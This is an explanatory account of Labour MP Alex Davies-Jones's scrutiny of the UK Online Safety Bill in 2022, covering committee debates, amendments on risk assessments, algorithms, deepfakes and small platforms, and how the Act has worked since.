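# Alex Davies-Jones and Labour's scrutiny of the Online Safety Bill in the House of Commons, 2022

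## The bill, the committee and the role of Davies-Jones

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a United Kingdom law that requires companies to assess and reduce the harm that people may encounter on their websites and apps. A Conservative government introduced it in the House of Commons as the Online Safety Bill in March 2022. Alex Davies-Jones, the Labour MP for Pontypridd in south Wales, led for the Opposition when a committee of MPs examined the bill line by line that June, and spoke for Labour again when it returned to the whole House. She was shadow minister for tech and the digital economy from December 2021 to November 2023, which made her the Opposition's counterpart to the minister in charge of the bill. She became a justice minister when Labour took office in July 2024, resigned in May 2026, calling on Prime Minister Keir Starmer to set a timetable for leaving, and returned as a justice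 minister under Andy Burnham in July 2026.

### What the bill set out to do

Before the bill, social media companies had largely written and policed their own rules. In an April 2022 Commons speech, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), Davies-Jones said this model was "simply failing" and welcomed the plan to have an independent regulator, Ofcom, oversee the companies. Ofcom already regulated broadcasters and some video-sharing platforms.

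The bill required each provider to write a risk assessment, setting out the harm its service might cause, and then take proportionate steps to reduce that harm. Ofcom would publish codes of practice describing steps that would meet these duties, though providers could choose other measures that also met them. Ofcom could demand information from companies and fine them up to 10% of their turnover.

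A provider's duties depended on the service it ran. Every service in scope, whatever its size, had to deal with illegal content. Services that children were likely to use had further duties to protect them. Category 1 services had the heaviest duties. This class was meant for the largest user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post or send. At first, Category 1 duties also covered content that was legal but harmful to adults, but the government dropped that part in December 2022. Part 5 of the bill separately required commercial pornography sites that publish their own material to keep children from seeing it.

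Kevin Bakhurst, one of Ofcom's two witnesses, told the committee that the regulator would look at platforms' systems rather than individual posts, because policing single pieces of content would be "unmanageable". The number of platforms alone would have made it so. The government's impact assessment estimated that 25,100 platforms were in scope and allowed that the number might be about 180,000. Davies-Jones cited both figures in the debate recorded in *Online Safety Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2022) in Hansard, the official report of what MPs say. A foreign service could fall under the bill if it had many British users, if it aimed at the British market, or if there were reasonable grounds to think it posed a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

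### From second reading to the Act

MPs first debate the principle of a bill at second reading. The bill then usually goes to a Public Bill Committee, a temporary committee that examines it clause by clause and can amend it. At report stage the whole House considers the committee's version and can change it again. Third reading is the last Commons vote before the bill goes to the House of Lords. The dates below come from UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (re-committed Clauses and Schedules)* (2022), except the 2023 dates, which come from Today's Family Lawyer's *house of commons overview of online safety bill* and UK Parliament's page on the bill.

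| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2022 | Introduction in the Commons |
| 19 April 2022 | Second reading |
| 24 and 26 May 2022 | Committee: evidence from witnesses |
| 7 to 28 June 2022 | Committee: line-by-line debate |
| 12 July 2022 | Report stage, first day |
| 5 December 2022 | Report stage, second day |
| 13 and 15 December 2022 | Recommittal: parts of the bill return to a committee |
| 17 January 2023 | Report stage, third day, and third reading |
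| 26 October 2023 | The bill becomes the Online Safety Act 2023 |

The Conservative Party changed its leader twice in the nearly five months between the first and second days of report stage. In late October Davies-Jones asked Damian Collins, then the minister in charge of the bill, why the government had pulled it from the following week's business. Collins answered that the timetable was a matter for the government's business managers. In her speech on 5 December, Davies-Jones (2022) said that three ministers and two secretaries of state had handled the bill, under three prime ministers.

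On the same day the government asked the House to send some of the bill's clauses back to a committee (to "recommit" the bill) so that ministers could rewrite them. MPs agreed by 314 votes to 216, according to Valerie Vaz (2022), a Labour MP who voted against. Davies-Jones complained that the House should be "moving forwards, not backwards". The December committee heard no witnesses, sat three times and considered only the clauses sent to it and the new clauses that went with them. Davies-Jones again spoke for Labour, facing a new minister, Paul Scully.

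### Seven votes against ten

The party balance on a Public Bill Committee follows that of the House of Commons, so the government always has a majority, as TheyWorkForYou notes in its guide to the proceedings. The June committee had 17 members: ten Conservative, five Labour and two Scottish National Party (SNP) MPs. Two other MPs, Sir Roger Gale and Christina Rees, took turns in the chair.

Labour and the SNP generally worked together. Kirsty Blackman, who led for the SNP, said at the end that the two parties had agreed on the "vast majority" of the amendments they put together. But the seven Opposition members voting together still lost to the ten Conservatives. With everyone present, an Opposition amendment needed two Conservatives to cross over for it to pass, by nine votes to eight.

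An amendment can be useful to an Opposition frontbencher in this position even without winning a vote. Gale explained the procedure on 7 June. The MP whose name is on the lead amendment of a group speaks first, other members join in, and the minister replies at the end. The mover then says whether to force a division, a formal vote with the ayes and noes recorded. A mover who is satisfied with the minister's answer can withdraw the amendment. On the last afternoon, Davies-Jones withdrew a new clause that would have let Ofcom share information with other British regulators. She accepted an assurance from Chris Philp, the minister who took the bill through the June committee, that clause 98 already gave Ofcom that power. The exchange left the bill's wording unchanged but put the government's reading of clause 98 on the record.

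The frontbencher also has to say something useful about clauses the party does not want to change. Davies-Jones shared this work with Barbara Keeley, a more experienced Labour MP. On the morning of 16 June, for instance, Davies-Jones spoke on Ofcom's guidance and general duties, while Keeley questioned Philp about the fees that would fund the regulator.

### The opening position

Davies-Jones set out Labour's position when line-by-line debate opened on 7 June. Labour welcomed the bill in principle and had backed it at second reading. Its main complaint was that the drafting pushed companies to deal with harmful content, often after the event, instead of "harmful systems, business models and algorithms". Dame Maria Miller, a Conservative who would press Philp on several points of her own, was more patient and expected him to urge members not to make the perfect the enemy of the good.

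Davies-Jones also told the committee that this was the first time she had led for the Opposition "in a Bill Committee of this magnitude", and apologised in advance for any procedural mistakes. The bill ran to 194 clauses. Labour had far less staff support than the government, as the closing speeches in Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill (Seventeenth sitting)* (2022) show. Keeley thanked two researchers, one in her own office and one in Davies-Jones's, for helping to prepare Labour's speaking notes. Philp thanked a team of civil servants, some of whom had worked on the policy for as long as five years. Outside help could make up part of the gap, and Keeley credited the children's charities and other organisations that had followed the bill throughout.

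### Amendment 127

In a short debate on 16 June, Davies-Jones moved amendment 127 to clause 69, which required Ofcom to write guidance for commercial pornography sites on their duty to keep children out but set no deadline. The amendment, typical of Labour's, would have added the words "within six months of this Act being passed".

Davies-Jones argued for it briefly. She said that Labour supported the clause, but that the country could not afford to "kick the can down the road" and that six months was an appropriate time for Ofcom to do the work.

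Philp replied that the government sympathised with the aim but gave several reasons for refusing. The secretary of state had to keep the power to decide when Part 5, which included the duty to write the guidance, came into force. Ofcom needed time to get the guidance right, since rushing it might leave loopholes for pornography providers to exploit. The government also planned to phase in the bill's duties, starting with illegal content. Ofcom had in any case promised to publish an implementation plan before the summer.

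The two sides disagreed about who should control the timing. A deadline that ran from the passing of the Act would have bound the secretary of state as well as Ofcom, because the government could no longer have held back this piece of Part 5 while it dealt with other harms. Philp's point about sequence was fair, since a regulator with many new tasks cannot do them all first. His point about loopholes was weaker, because he did not say how long careful guidance would take or propose a later deadline than Labour's. The Act passed on 26 October 2023, so the amendment would have required the guidance by late April 2024.

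The committee rejected the amendment by 8 votes to 3, according to Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill (Eleventh sitting)* (2022), a copy of the record. The debate and vote took about four minutes. Eight Conservatives attended that morning, along with Davies-Jones, Keeley and Blackman, so the result matches the parties' attendance. Four Opposition members were away, among them Kim Leadbeater, the Labour MP for Batley and Spen, because it was the anniversary of the murder of Jo Cox, a former Labour MP. Their votes would not have changed the outcome. On 28 June all seven Opposition members attended, and an SNP proposal still fell by 9 votes to 7.

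### What the committee stage produced

The charitable foundation Carnegie UK published the fullest outside assessment a week after the committee finished. In *What's next?*, Woods, Perrin and colleagues (2022) judged that the government's strategy had been to accept no Opposition amendments and to make only a handful of its own. Philp expressed "sympathy" with a great many Labour and SNP proposals, some of which Conservative members also supported in principle, but this did not lead to changes in the text. Davies-Jones likewise told the House on 12 July that the government had voted against every amendment Labour put forward.

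Woods and Perrin had both given evidence to the committee, and Carnegie had campaigned for more than four years for a stronger bill. Their review is nonetheless fair to both sides, and it credits the committee with clearing up several points. Philp confirmed, for example, that a person who only browses a site counts as its user, even without an account. He also said that Ofcom was free to write a code of practice on violence against women and girls, although the bill would not require it to. Woods and Perrin were worried by how often the minister answered an amendment with a reassurance that the bill's wording did not support. He promised, for instance, that the secretary of state would use a power to direct Ofcom only in exceptional circumstances, but the bill contained no such limit. At one point he suggested that future regulators might consult Hansard to learn what the government had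 meant.

Published figures for the length of this scrutiny differ. Woods and colleagues counted about 26 hours of line-by-line debate. Philp, in his closing speech, spoke of nine days and "50-odd hours in total", and Davies-Jones told the House in July that members had debated the bill for more than 50 hours over the past month, according to Parallel Parliament's *51 Alex Davies-Jones debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media*. Philp's nine days must include the two days of evidence, since line-by-line debate took only seven, but the four evidence sittings would each have had to last about six hours to bring the total to 50. The 26-hour count is believable, since it works out at two hours for each of the 13 debating sittings, and the figure of 50 is probably a generous round number.

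Labour did win some promises, and Leadbeater had pressed for the two clearest. One concerned people who send flashing images to those with epilepsy to cause a seizure. Leadbeater proposed a specific offence, which campaigners called Zach's law. Philp rejected her wording but committed the government to creating the offence, which the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, had already proposed. He would not say whether it would go into this bill or another, because ministers had not yet agreed on that collectively. Carnegie's reviewers noted that Philp came under more pressure from his own side on this issue than on any other. Two Conservatives on the committee, Dean Russell and Caroline Ansell, had lobbied him in public and in private, and the Opposition needed two Conservative votes.

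The other promise concerned Russia Today, the Russian state broadcaster. The bill exempted material from recognised news publishers so that platforms would not take down journalism. Ellen Judson of the think tank Demos suggested in evidence that the test was too easy to pass, because an extremist could set up a website, add a complaints policy and an editorial code, and claim to be a news publisher. On 26 May Davies-Jones raised Russia Today with Matt Rogerson, a witness speaking for news publishers, who doubted that it would qualify under the bill's definitions. In October she told MPs that the minister had responded to an amendment from Leadbeater by promising to exclude Russia Today, and that the government now planned an amendment to exclude sanctioned news outlets. Carnegie's review does not list this among the government's commitments. If Rogerson was right, the promise changed little,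 since the bill already left Russia Today outside the exemption. Davies-Jones objected instead that most outlets spreading disinformation are far more obscure than Russia Today and less likely to be sanctioned.

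## Platform design, algorithms and artificial intelligence

Labour complained that the bill targeted harmful content instead of harmful systems. It argued that much of the harm people meet online comes from how a service works, including what it recommends, whom it lets strangers contact and how fast a post can spread. Deleting a post after people have seen it changes none of this, so the service can spread the next harmful post in the same way. Labour therefore argued that a law meant to reduce harm should make companies change the design of their services.

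Davies-Jones credited the underlying idea to Lorna Woods and Will Perrin, two of the Carnegie reviewers, who had proposed a duty of care for social media some years earlier. They compared a platform to a property open to the public, whose owner is responsible for the space. The owner has to mend a broken stair, even if staff promptly help people who fall on it.

Davies-Jones supported the point about deletion with a recent case. In May 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, livestreamed a racist mass shooting on Twitch. She told the committee, in the debate Hansard records for 7 June, that Twitch cut the stream after about two minutes but the video kept reappearing elsewhere. Few moderators could have acted faster, but the removal still came too late to stop the video from spreading.

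Ministers accepted most of this reasoning. Philp said that the companies had failed to "rein in or temper their algorithms" because they put profit before protection, and that the bill applied to systems and processes throughout. He added that Damian Collins, who had chaired the joint committee on the draft bill and would soon replace him as minister, had said the same at second reading. The two sides disagreed over whether the wording already did what they both wanted, and Philp usually responded to amendments by saying that it did.

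Systems and content are also harder to separate than those who make this argument suggest. A regulator cannot call a recommendation system harmful without some view of what the system should not recommend, so even a law about design needs a list of harmful material.

### Molly Russell and the recommendation loop

Davies-Jones spoke in a debate on online harms in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 26 October 2022, according to Parallel Parliament. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London who died in November 2017, had ended less than four weeks earlier. The coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content.

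A recommendation algorithm picks from millions of posts those it predicts a user will look at, like or save, based on what that user has done before. If a depressed girl pauses over a post about sadness and saves it, the system counts this as interest, though it may be a symptom of her illness, and shows her several more. Some of them are bleaker, and if she lingers on those, the next batch includes more like them. She can therefore be shown self-harm material without searching for it and without anyone at the company deciding to send it to her.

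The evidence at the inquest fitted this pattern. In the last six months of her life, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Pinterest emailed her suggestions of further images about depression. The coroner found that algorithms had led to "binge periods" of material, some of which she had not requested. Removing any one of the posts would have changed little. However, an inquest cannot measure how much the feeds added to an illness she already had, and the coroner concluded only that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

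### Publishing the risk assessments

If design causes harm, outsiders need to know what companies have learned about their own designs. Amendment 10 would have made every provider publish its assessment of the risk from illegal content and send it to Ofcom without being asked. Davies-Jones argued that if only the regulator saw the assessment, companies would play down their risks and treat it as a "tick-box exercise".

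Keeley, who proposed the same duty for children's risk assessments, had evidence that companies would not publish them voluntarily. In October 2021 the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) led 60 child protection organisations in asking Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to publish its assessments. Meta refused, saying that they were live documents and that it would share them only with the data protection regulator, as the law required.

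Philp thought that 25,000 assessments, many from tiny companies that posed almost no risk, would overwhelm Ofcom. He also warned that full publication would show criminals where a platform's defences were weak, and noted that clause 64 already required Ofcom to demand yearly transparency reports from the larger services. The objection about Ofcom's workload applied to only half of the amendment, since a company can publish an assessment on its own website without creating work for Ofcom. The warning about criminals was stronger, at least for the passages on how a company detects child abuse. Blackman suggested, as a compromise, that Ofcom publish the assessments of the very biggest platforms, but Philp thought the risk of exposing weaknesses applied to them too.

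The committee rejected amendment 10 by 9 votes to 5. It rejected amendment 12, the equivalent for the assessments of harm to adults that Category 1 services would make, by the same margin. The two SNP members voted for neither amendment, although they voted with Labour in most of the day's other divisions.

In response to amendment 12, Philp relied on clause 13, which already required platforms to publish the findings in their terms of service. Within months that answer no longer held, because clause 13 was dropped in December 2022 along with the duties on content harmful to adults. Amendment 10 fared better in the long run. The Act requires the largest services to publish a summary of their assessments of illegal content and of risks to children, and to send Ofcom the full record. This is close to Blackman's compromise, except that the company writes the summary the public sees.

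### Harm that moves between platforms

On 7 June, Davies-Jones moved another set of amendments, to clauses 8 and 9 on illegal content. The wording and votes below come from Hansard's *All 2 Public Bill Committees debates in the Commons on 7th Jun* (2022).

| Amendment | Words it would have added | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (clause 8) | "publish the illegal content risk assessment and proactively supply this to OFCOM" | 5–9 |
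| 12 (clause 12) | "publish the adults' risk assessment and proactively supply this to OFCOM" | 5–9 |
| 19 (clause 8) | assess the risk of harm when people use the service "in conjunction with" other regulated platforms | 7–9 |
| 25 (clause 8) | "production," so that assessments covered the making of illegal content | 7–9 |
| 18 (clause 9) | minimise content that "reasonably foreseeably facilitates or aids the discovery" of priority illegal content | 7–9 |
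| 20 (clause 9) | cover users "directed while on the service towards priority illegal content" hosted elsewhere | 7–9 |
| 21 (clause 9) | "collaborate with other companies to take reasonable and proportionate measures" | 7–9 |
| 26 (clause 9) | "prevent the production of illegal content by means of the service" | no vote |

Amendments 19, 20 and 21 concerned abuse that starts on one service and continues on another. Davies-Jones told the committee about a boy the NSPCC called Ben. When he was 14, a man posing as a girl approached him on Facebook, then used threats to make him send images and perform sex acts live on Skype. The man shared the recordings with five others, and the abuse lasted two years. Each company could see only its own part of the abuse. Davies-Jones said offenders also used a design feature, Facebook's automatic friend suggestions, to find and contact large numbers of children.

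Philp answered that the bill already covered the problem. Clause 8 required providers to assess the illegal content that users might encounter "by means of the service", and according to the government's legal advice this included content on another site that the service led users to. That reading works well for a link from one site to another, but less well for Ben's case, because the harm moved with a conversation and the first company needed a way to warn the second.

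A duty to collaborate would have met that need. Philp said that the bill would in practice expect companies to work together and that Ofcom could intervene if they did not. Davies-Jones cited legal advice that competition law would impede cooperation unless statute clearly required or allowed it, and that companies might use competition law as an excuse. When Philp spoke again, he responded to a different part of her speech and did not address competition law. The Act kept the phrase "by means of the service" and created no general duty to collaborate.

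Amendment 18 dealt with what campaigners call breadcrumbing. Offenders post material that stays just inside the law, such as carefully edited pictures or profiles in the name of a known victim, to find one another and direct people to illegal images elsewhere. Davies-Jones said that such profiles drew 6 million interactions in the first quarter of 2021. She also described Facebook groups for people with an interest in children celebrating their eighth, ninth or tenth birthdays. Several had more than 50,000 members and stayed up after complaints to Meta, whose algorithms suggested more such groups to those who joined. Philp replied that the bill's list of priority offences included preparing, encouraging and assisting child abuse. Those offences would cover an offender whose posts direct others to abuse, but a company might still struggle to recognise such posts. Under the amendment, companies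 would have to look for material that was not yet plainly criminal.

Davies-Jones's amendments 25 and 26 addressed livestreamed abuse. The usual detection tools compare uploads with known images, so they miss new material, and a live stream leaves no stored file to compare. Philp argued that the word "presence" in clause 8 covered content that appeared on a service even briefly, as on Snapchat. When asked how anyone would prove that a deleted image had been there, he said that proof was a separate question.

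Labour wanted similar changes for search engines. Philp objected that search services cannot produce illegal content and can only help people search. This was a sufficient answer to the amendments, which concerned production. However, search engines also suggest queries as people type, and a suggestion can lead someone towards material they had not set out to find.

### Artificial intelligence and virtual reality

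Davies-Jones raised artificial intelligence on the first morning of line-by-line debate. She said the bill covered like buttons and emojis but "fails to consider how technologies such as artificial intelligence will sit within the framework". Her first example was DeepNude, an app that used neural networks to turn photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. She dated it to 2016, though it appeared in 2019. Her second was Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual reality service. A researcher from the campaign group SumOfUs had reported that another user sexually assaulted her avatar there while others watched. Davies-Jones wrongly called Horizon Worlds an artificial intelligence system, and the two examples raised different legal questions.

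Philp said the bill was "tech agnostic" because it set duties and named harms without naming technologies, so it would apply to inventions not yet foreseen. He was right about virtual reality. The Act's test is whether users of a service can encounter what other users post or share, and a virtual world meets that test as easily as a website. Woods and colleagues listed this among the useful clarifications the committee obtained.

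The same test left a gap for AI, because no other user has posted what a chatbot produces for a person talking to it alone. The 2023 Act did not cover such a chatbot unless it also searched the web, let users share its output or generated pornography. The law was therefore "tech agnostic" only about services that carry material between people. In February 2026 the government said that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Ofcom has meanwhile added research on chatbots to its register of suicide and self-harm risks, as its *New priority offences* explains.

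There was a similar gap around nudification apps. Miller returned to Davies-Jones's example and asked Philp whether the bill would outlaw such software and, if not, what he would do about it. His reply covered gaming, app stores and disinformation but did not answer her question. According to Ofcom, by May 2026 Parliament had legislated to ban nudification tools and to require platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours.

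### Synthetic media

Davies-Jones came back to AI on the last day of the committee with a new clause on "synthetic media content", or deepfakes. It would have required the secretary of state to lay before Parliament a report on the harm they caused, particularly to people working in entertainment. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Sixteenth sitting)* (2022) has most of her speech, which relied heavily on performers' unions. The American Screen Actors Guild estimated that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and depicted women. A survey by Equity, the British actors' union, found that 65% of performers, and 93% of audio artists, thought AI threatened their work. A union's survey of its own members measures worry better than it measures lost jobs, but Davies-Jones also cited the case of Bev Standing, a Canadian voice artist who had won a settlement from TikTok after it synthesised her voice without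 her consent.

British law lets performers control recordings of their performances and copies of those recordings. Citing Mathilde Pavis, a law lecturer at the University of Exeter, Davies-Jones said that an AI system can imitate a performance without recording or copying it, so that law does not cover the imitation.

Philp answered that the bill already dealt with harmful deepfakes, according to Streetguide's copy of the afternoon debate. A fake video of a politician urging people to attack poll workers, for example, would be illegal content. Davies-Jones asked whether platforms would dare to remove a fake that spread disinformation on the eve of an election, given their duty under clause 15 to take account of content of democratic importance. Philp said that the protection covered only genuine content, so a fake would not qualify. This removed one reason for platforms to leave the video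 up, but gave them no duty to take it down. A lie about a politician may break no law, and the "legal but harmful" list on which Philp also relied disappeared six months later.

She withdrew the clause without a vote. It would have produced only a report, but it put the subject on the record. The Online Safety Act later made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent. In January 2025 Davies-Jones, by then minister for victims, was able to act on part of the subject herself when she announced that the government would make it a crime to create one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did so. These offences concern intimate images and do not protect an actor whose voice a company has imitated.

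### Tools that users have to find

Some of Labour's proposals concerned controls for users. Clause 14 of the original bill required Category 1 services to let adults filter out people who had not verified their identity. Amendment 46, which Davies-Jones moved on 7 June, would also have let them see who was verified. Philp said users would already be able to tell, because anyone who filtered out unverified accounts would know that the remaining accounts were verified. Blackman called this "a rubbish argument" because someone who receives a threat may want to check the sender without hiding every unverified account. She was right about the logic, but the committee rejected the amendment by 8 votes to 6.

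Davies-Jones told the committee in the same debate that she had posted an opinion about the Depp–Heard court case the previous Thursday and received rape and death threats, mostly from anonymous accounts. She had reported them to Twitter and heard nothing back.

Default settings mattered more once the adult safety duties had gone, because adults then had to rely largely on tools for screening out certain kinds of content. Labour backed amendment 43 when the bill returned to the House on 17 January 2023. According to Vaz in *Online Safety Bill Remaining Stages*, the amendment would have replaced "made available to" with "in operation by default for". MPs rejected it by 316 votes to 237.

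The argument for turning filters on by default is that most people never change a default, and someone in a crisis is especially unlikely to look for a filter. The argument against is that this hides lawful material from adults who have not asked for protection. As a compromise, the Act requires platforms to offer registered adults an early choice between keeping each default and changing it. This duty applies only to Category 1 services, and Ofcom did not publish the register naming them until 10 July 2026, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026).

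### Recommendation systems since the Act

The text of the Act is as much about systems as Philp and Collins said. Its opening section states that services should be "safe by design". Section 10, the successor to clause 9, requires "proportionate measures relating to the design or operation of the service", and lists algorithms among the things those measures should cover. But the duties to protect children still apply to kinds of content, such as material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. This scheme is poorly suited to features that harm children regardless of the content shown, for instance by keeping them scrolling at night.

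In December 2022, Blackman tried to fill that gap with amendment 98, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022). It would have required services to mitigate harm to children from "habit-forming features", including notifications, displays of other users' approval and algorithmic feeds. The Act sets a milder requirement that companies consider in their risk assessments how features such as automatic play affect the time children spend on a service.

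Ofcom's rules for protecting children took effect in July 2025. They contain more than 40 measures, including one that directs companies to adjust their algorithms to filter harmful content out of children's feeds, as the BBC's *Overhaul algorithms and age checks or face fines, tech firms told* reported. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, defended the rules with the argument Labour had used in opposition, saying that most children do not search for such material and "it just lands in their feeds".

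In December 2025 the regulator, Ofcom (2025), asked more of services, telling them to prioritise the risks of personalised feeds. It also wanted high-risk services to use automated tools to detect new child abuse images, where the tools were accurate enough. Davies-Jones had raised the problem of detecting new images in relation to livestreaming. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) describes public demands to the platforms children use most, including safer feeds and rigorous product testing.

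The results so far are poor. A recent Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. Keeley, now Baroness Keeley, cited the report on 3 November 2026 as she opened a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on how the Act was working, which she chaired. The witnesses included Collins, Woods and Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Conservative culture secretary (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

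Wright suggested that a flat figure did not necessarily mean the Act had failed, since online harms keep multiplying and the Act might be holding them level. This is possible, but a comparison over time cannot test it unless there is also an estimate of what exposure would have been without the Act. He said more firmly that Ofcom was unwilling to do all that the Act allowed.

Woods explained that she had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but its codes concentrated on two things that the Act specifically required: effective systems for taking down content, and strong age checks. If she is right, the regulator did most where Parliament had been most specific, which counts against Philp's habit in 2022 of telling the committee that general wording already covered a point. Her explanation is incomplete, since the Act names algorithms too. But it names them in a list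 of areas to consider, whereas the duties on takedown and age checks prescribe a result.

Collins, who had succeeded Philp as minister, disagreed with Ofcom about what the Act requires. He said that Ofcom's written evidence denied that platforms have any duty to look for illegal content proactively, whereas he read section 10 as requiring them to prevent users from encountering it. Labour had objected on the first morning of the committee to platforms waiting for complaints, and Collins was now arguing that the Act already forbade this. Woods did not want to replace the Act. She said that a new law would give companies a reason to stop complying with the present one, and that enforcement had only just begun.

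## Small platforms that do serious harm

The bill's heaviest duties applied only to the largest services. Davies-Jones thought this left out some of the worst places on the internet, the small forums and video sites where extremists gather. From April 2022 she argued that the law should classify services by the danger they posed, whatever their size.

### How a service got into Category 1

The duties on illegal content and on protecting children did not depend on a service's size. Ofcom would decide whether a service had further duties by comparing it with thresholds that the secretary of state would set in regulations.

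To enter Category 1, a service needed both more than a certain number of users and certain functions, such as letting people forward posts. A service with few users therefore stayed out of Category 1, regardless of what happened on it. Category 2B covered other sizeable user-to-user services and imposed lighter duties, such as transparency reports.

| Duty | Who had it in June 2022 | Who had it after December 2022 |
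|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risk from illegal content | Every service | Every service |
| Protect children | Services children were likely to use | Services children were likely to use |
| Assess the risk to adults from listed kinds of lawful content, and set and apply terms on it | Category 1 | No service |
| Give adults tools to control what they see | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Remove posts or ban users only as the terms of service or the law allow, and enforce those terms | No service | Category 1 |

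A forum might have 20,000 British users, nearly all adults, who trade memes about the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. Under the bill as it stood in June 2022, its owner would have had to assess the risk of terrorist material, threats and incitement to violence, and act on the findings. Ofcom could have fined an owner who did not. But the owner would not have had to consider how lawful racist material might affect readers, explain how the forum treated it, or let users filter it out.

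Category 1 status would have added those duties without forcing the owner to delete any lawful post. Philp told MPs at second reading that the government was "not compelling social media firms to remove content", and that the largest firms only had to assess the risk, publish clear terms and apply them consistently (Hansard, *2nd reading*, 2022). A forum that existed to host racist material could have stated that purpose in its terms and still complied. Category 1 status would have made such a forum more transparent and more expensive to run, but some advocates of the status suggested it would do more.

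### Size versus harm

In the same debate Davies-Jones attacked the "rather arbitrary categorisation of platforms based on size versus harm", according to Parallel Parliament. She named 4chan, an anonymous message board, and BitChute, a video site popular with the far right, and said that many of their users were "highly motivated to promote extremely dangerous content". Her information came partly from campaigners. In its *Online Safety Bill Second Reading Briefing* (2022), the anti-extremism group HOPE not hate included putting small platforms used by the far right into Category 1 among its main requests. Philp promised to "give some thought" to the problem.

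On 24 May, Davies-Jones asked Ofcom's two witnesses whether the regulator would prefer categories based on risk. According to Hansard, Richard Wronka, a director in Ofcom's online safety policy team, said he understood the concerns but doubted whether a "purely risk-based" system would be workable with so many services in scope. Ofcom can check how many users a service has and what they can do there, but it would have had to judge the risk of every service and be ready to defend each judgement in court.

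She then asked how soon Ofcom could move a Category 2B platform into Category 1 if it grew very quickly while spreading disinformation and other harmful content, and what would happen in the meantime. Wronka said the platform's transparency reports would help reveal problems, and Ofcom would monitor its growth, partly through data analysis. Once the platform passed the thresholds, Ofcom would act as quickly as a "robust regulatory process" allowed. Bakhurst added that Ofcom already regulated some small video-sharing platforms and focused on high-risk content there.

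Davies-Jones still wanted to know what could stop the platform while it waited to be recategorised. Wronka replied that Ofcom would regulate it from the outset for illegal content and, potentially, for the protection of children, whatever its category. The category determined only whether the "legal but harmful" provisions for adults applied, which he described as "more a transparency and accountability measure". The gap therefore looked smaller than she had implied, but it still existed, since Ofcom gave no time limit for recategorising a service and could not apply the extra duties sooner.

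### Amendments 80 to 82

Wronka objected to a system based purely on risk. A mixed system, in which Ofcom kept the size thresholds and added a few very dangerous small services, would have been much easier to run. Blackman proposed such a system for the SNP on 16 June. Amendment 80 would have added "the assessed risk of harm" to the matters the thresholds had to cover, and amendment 81 would have required at least one condition about risk. Amendment 82 would have put any service with a very high assessed risk into Category 1, regardless of its number of users. Blackman called the lack of such a rule "the biggest failing of the entire Bill".

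Davies-Jones supported all three in a speech available on Streetguide. A teacher had told her about a 15-year-old boy who searched Google for "Why can't I get a girlfriend?" and ended up on sites that taught him to hate women. She also mentioned the shooting in Keyham, in Plymouth, and the "incel" culture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. She then discussed suicide forums and said the evidence shows that when a suicide method becomes better known, more people die by suicide overall, not just by that method. Blackman pointed out that newspapers and broadcasters already limited what they reported for this reason.

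Keeley added evidence from Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust about the Buffalo gunman, who had written that five minutes on a 4chan board restored his motivation whenever he doubted whether to attack.

These cases showed that small sites could do great harm, but not all of them were evidence that Category 1 would prevent it. Davies-Jones acknowledged that the boy, as a child, came under different provisions. The Buffalo gunman lived in the United States, so a British risk assessment would probably have changed little of what he read. The suicide forums were her best example, because much of their material was lawful, their users included adults in crisis, and a published assessment might at least have made the danger harder to deny.

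Philp replied that the duties on illegal content and children applied whatever a platform's size, and that the secretary of state could lower the size threshold later. He also found a drafting fault. The schedule joined its conditions with "and", so adding risk to the list would have left the size threshold in place. He was right about amendment 80, and amendment 81 would if anything have added another condition. But amendment 82 avoided the problem by making very high risk sufficient on its own, and he did not discuss it separately.

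Blackman wanted a vote on amendment 82 even if amendment 80 was defeated. Gale ruled that amendments 81 and 82 depended on amendment 80, so the committee voted only on amendment 80, whose drafting Philp had criticised. The committee rejected it by 8 votes to 3, and the other two fell as a result. Philp had said that the government's work on small platforms "continues at pace".

### The end of the legal but harmful duties

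By December the government had moved in the opposite direction. On 13 December Scully asked the recommittal committee to delete clauses 12 and 13, which contained the Category 1 duties on content harmful to adults. He argued on free speech grounds that governments should not decide which lawful content is harmful and then make companies assess it, and that doing so "may encourage companies to remove legal speech". A company that risks a large fine for handling a listed subject badly has a reason to delete too much of it. Nick Fletcher, a Conservative member, objected to a secretary of state deciding what people could say, because what offended one person might not offend another.

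Collins, now a backbencher again, made a more careful case for the same change. He did not think the clauses infringed free speech, because they had never required anyone to remove a lawful post. Philp had also rejected the charge of censorship at second reading. Collins argued that if some kind of speech was bad enough to regulate, Parliament should make it an offence through the proper process. Otherwise, Ofcom should hold companies to their own published rules. Blackman asked why ministers now saw such a threat in clauses that had never forced anyone to remove lawful posts.

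Davies-Jones called the proposal "absolutely shocking" and asked whether Scully believed that vulnerability to harm disappeared at 18. She was most persuasive about terms of service. The government's replacement duties would make Category 1 companies enforce their own terms but set no minimum requirements for terms concerning adults, so a company could drop an inconvenient rule and leave Ofcom with nothing to enforce. Her example, recorded in Hansard, was Twitter, which had suspended at least 11,000 accounts under its rules on Covid misinformation, then stopped enforcing them in late November 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company.

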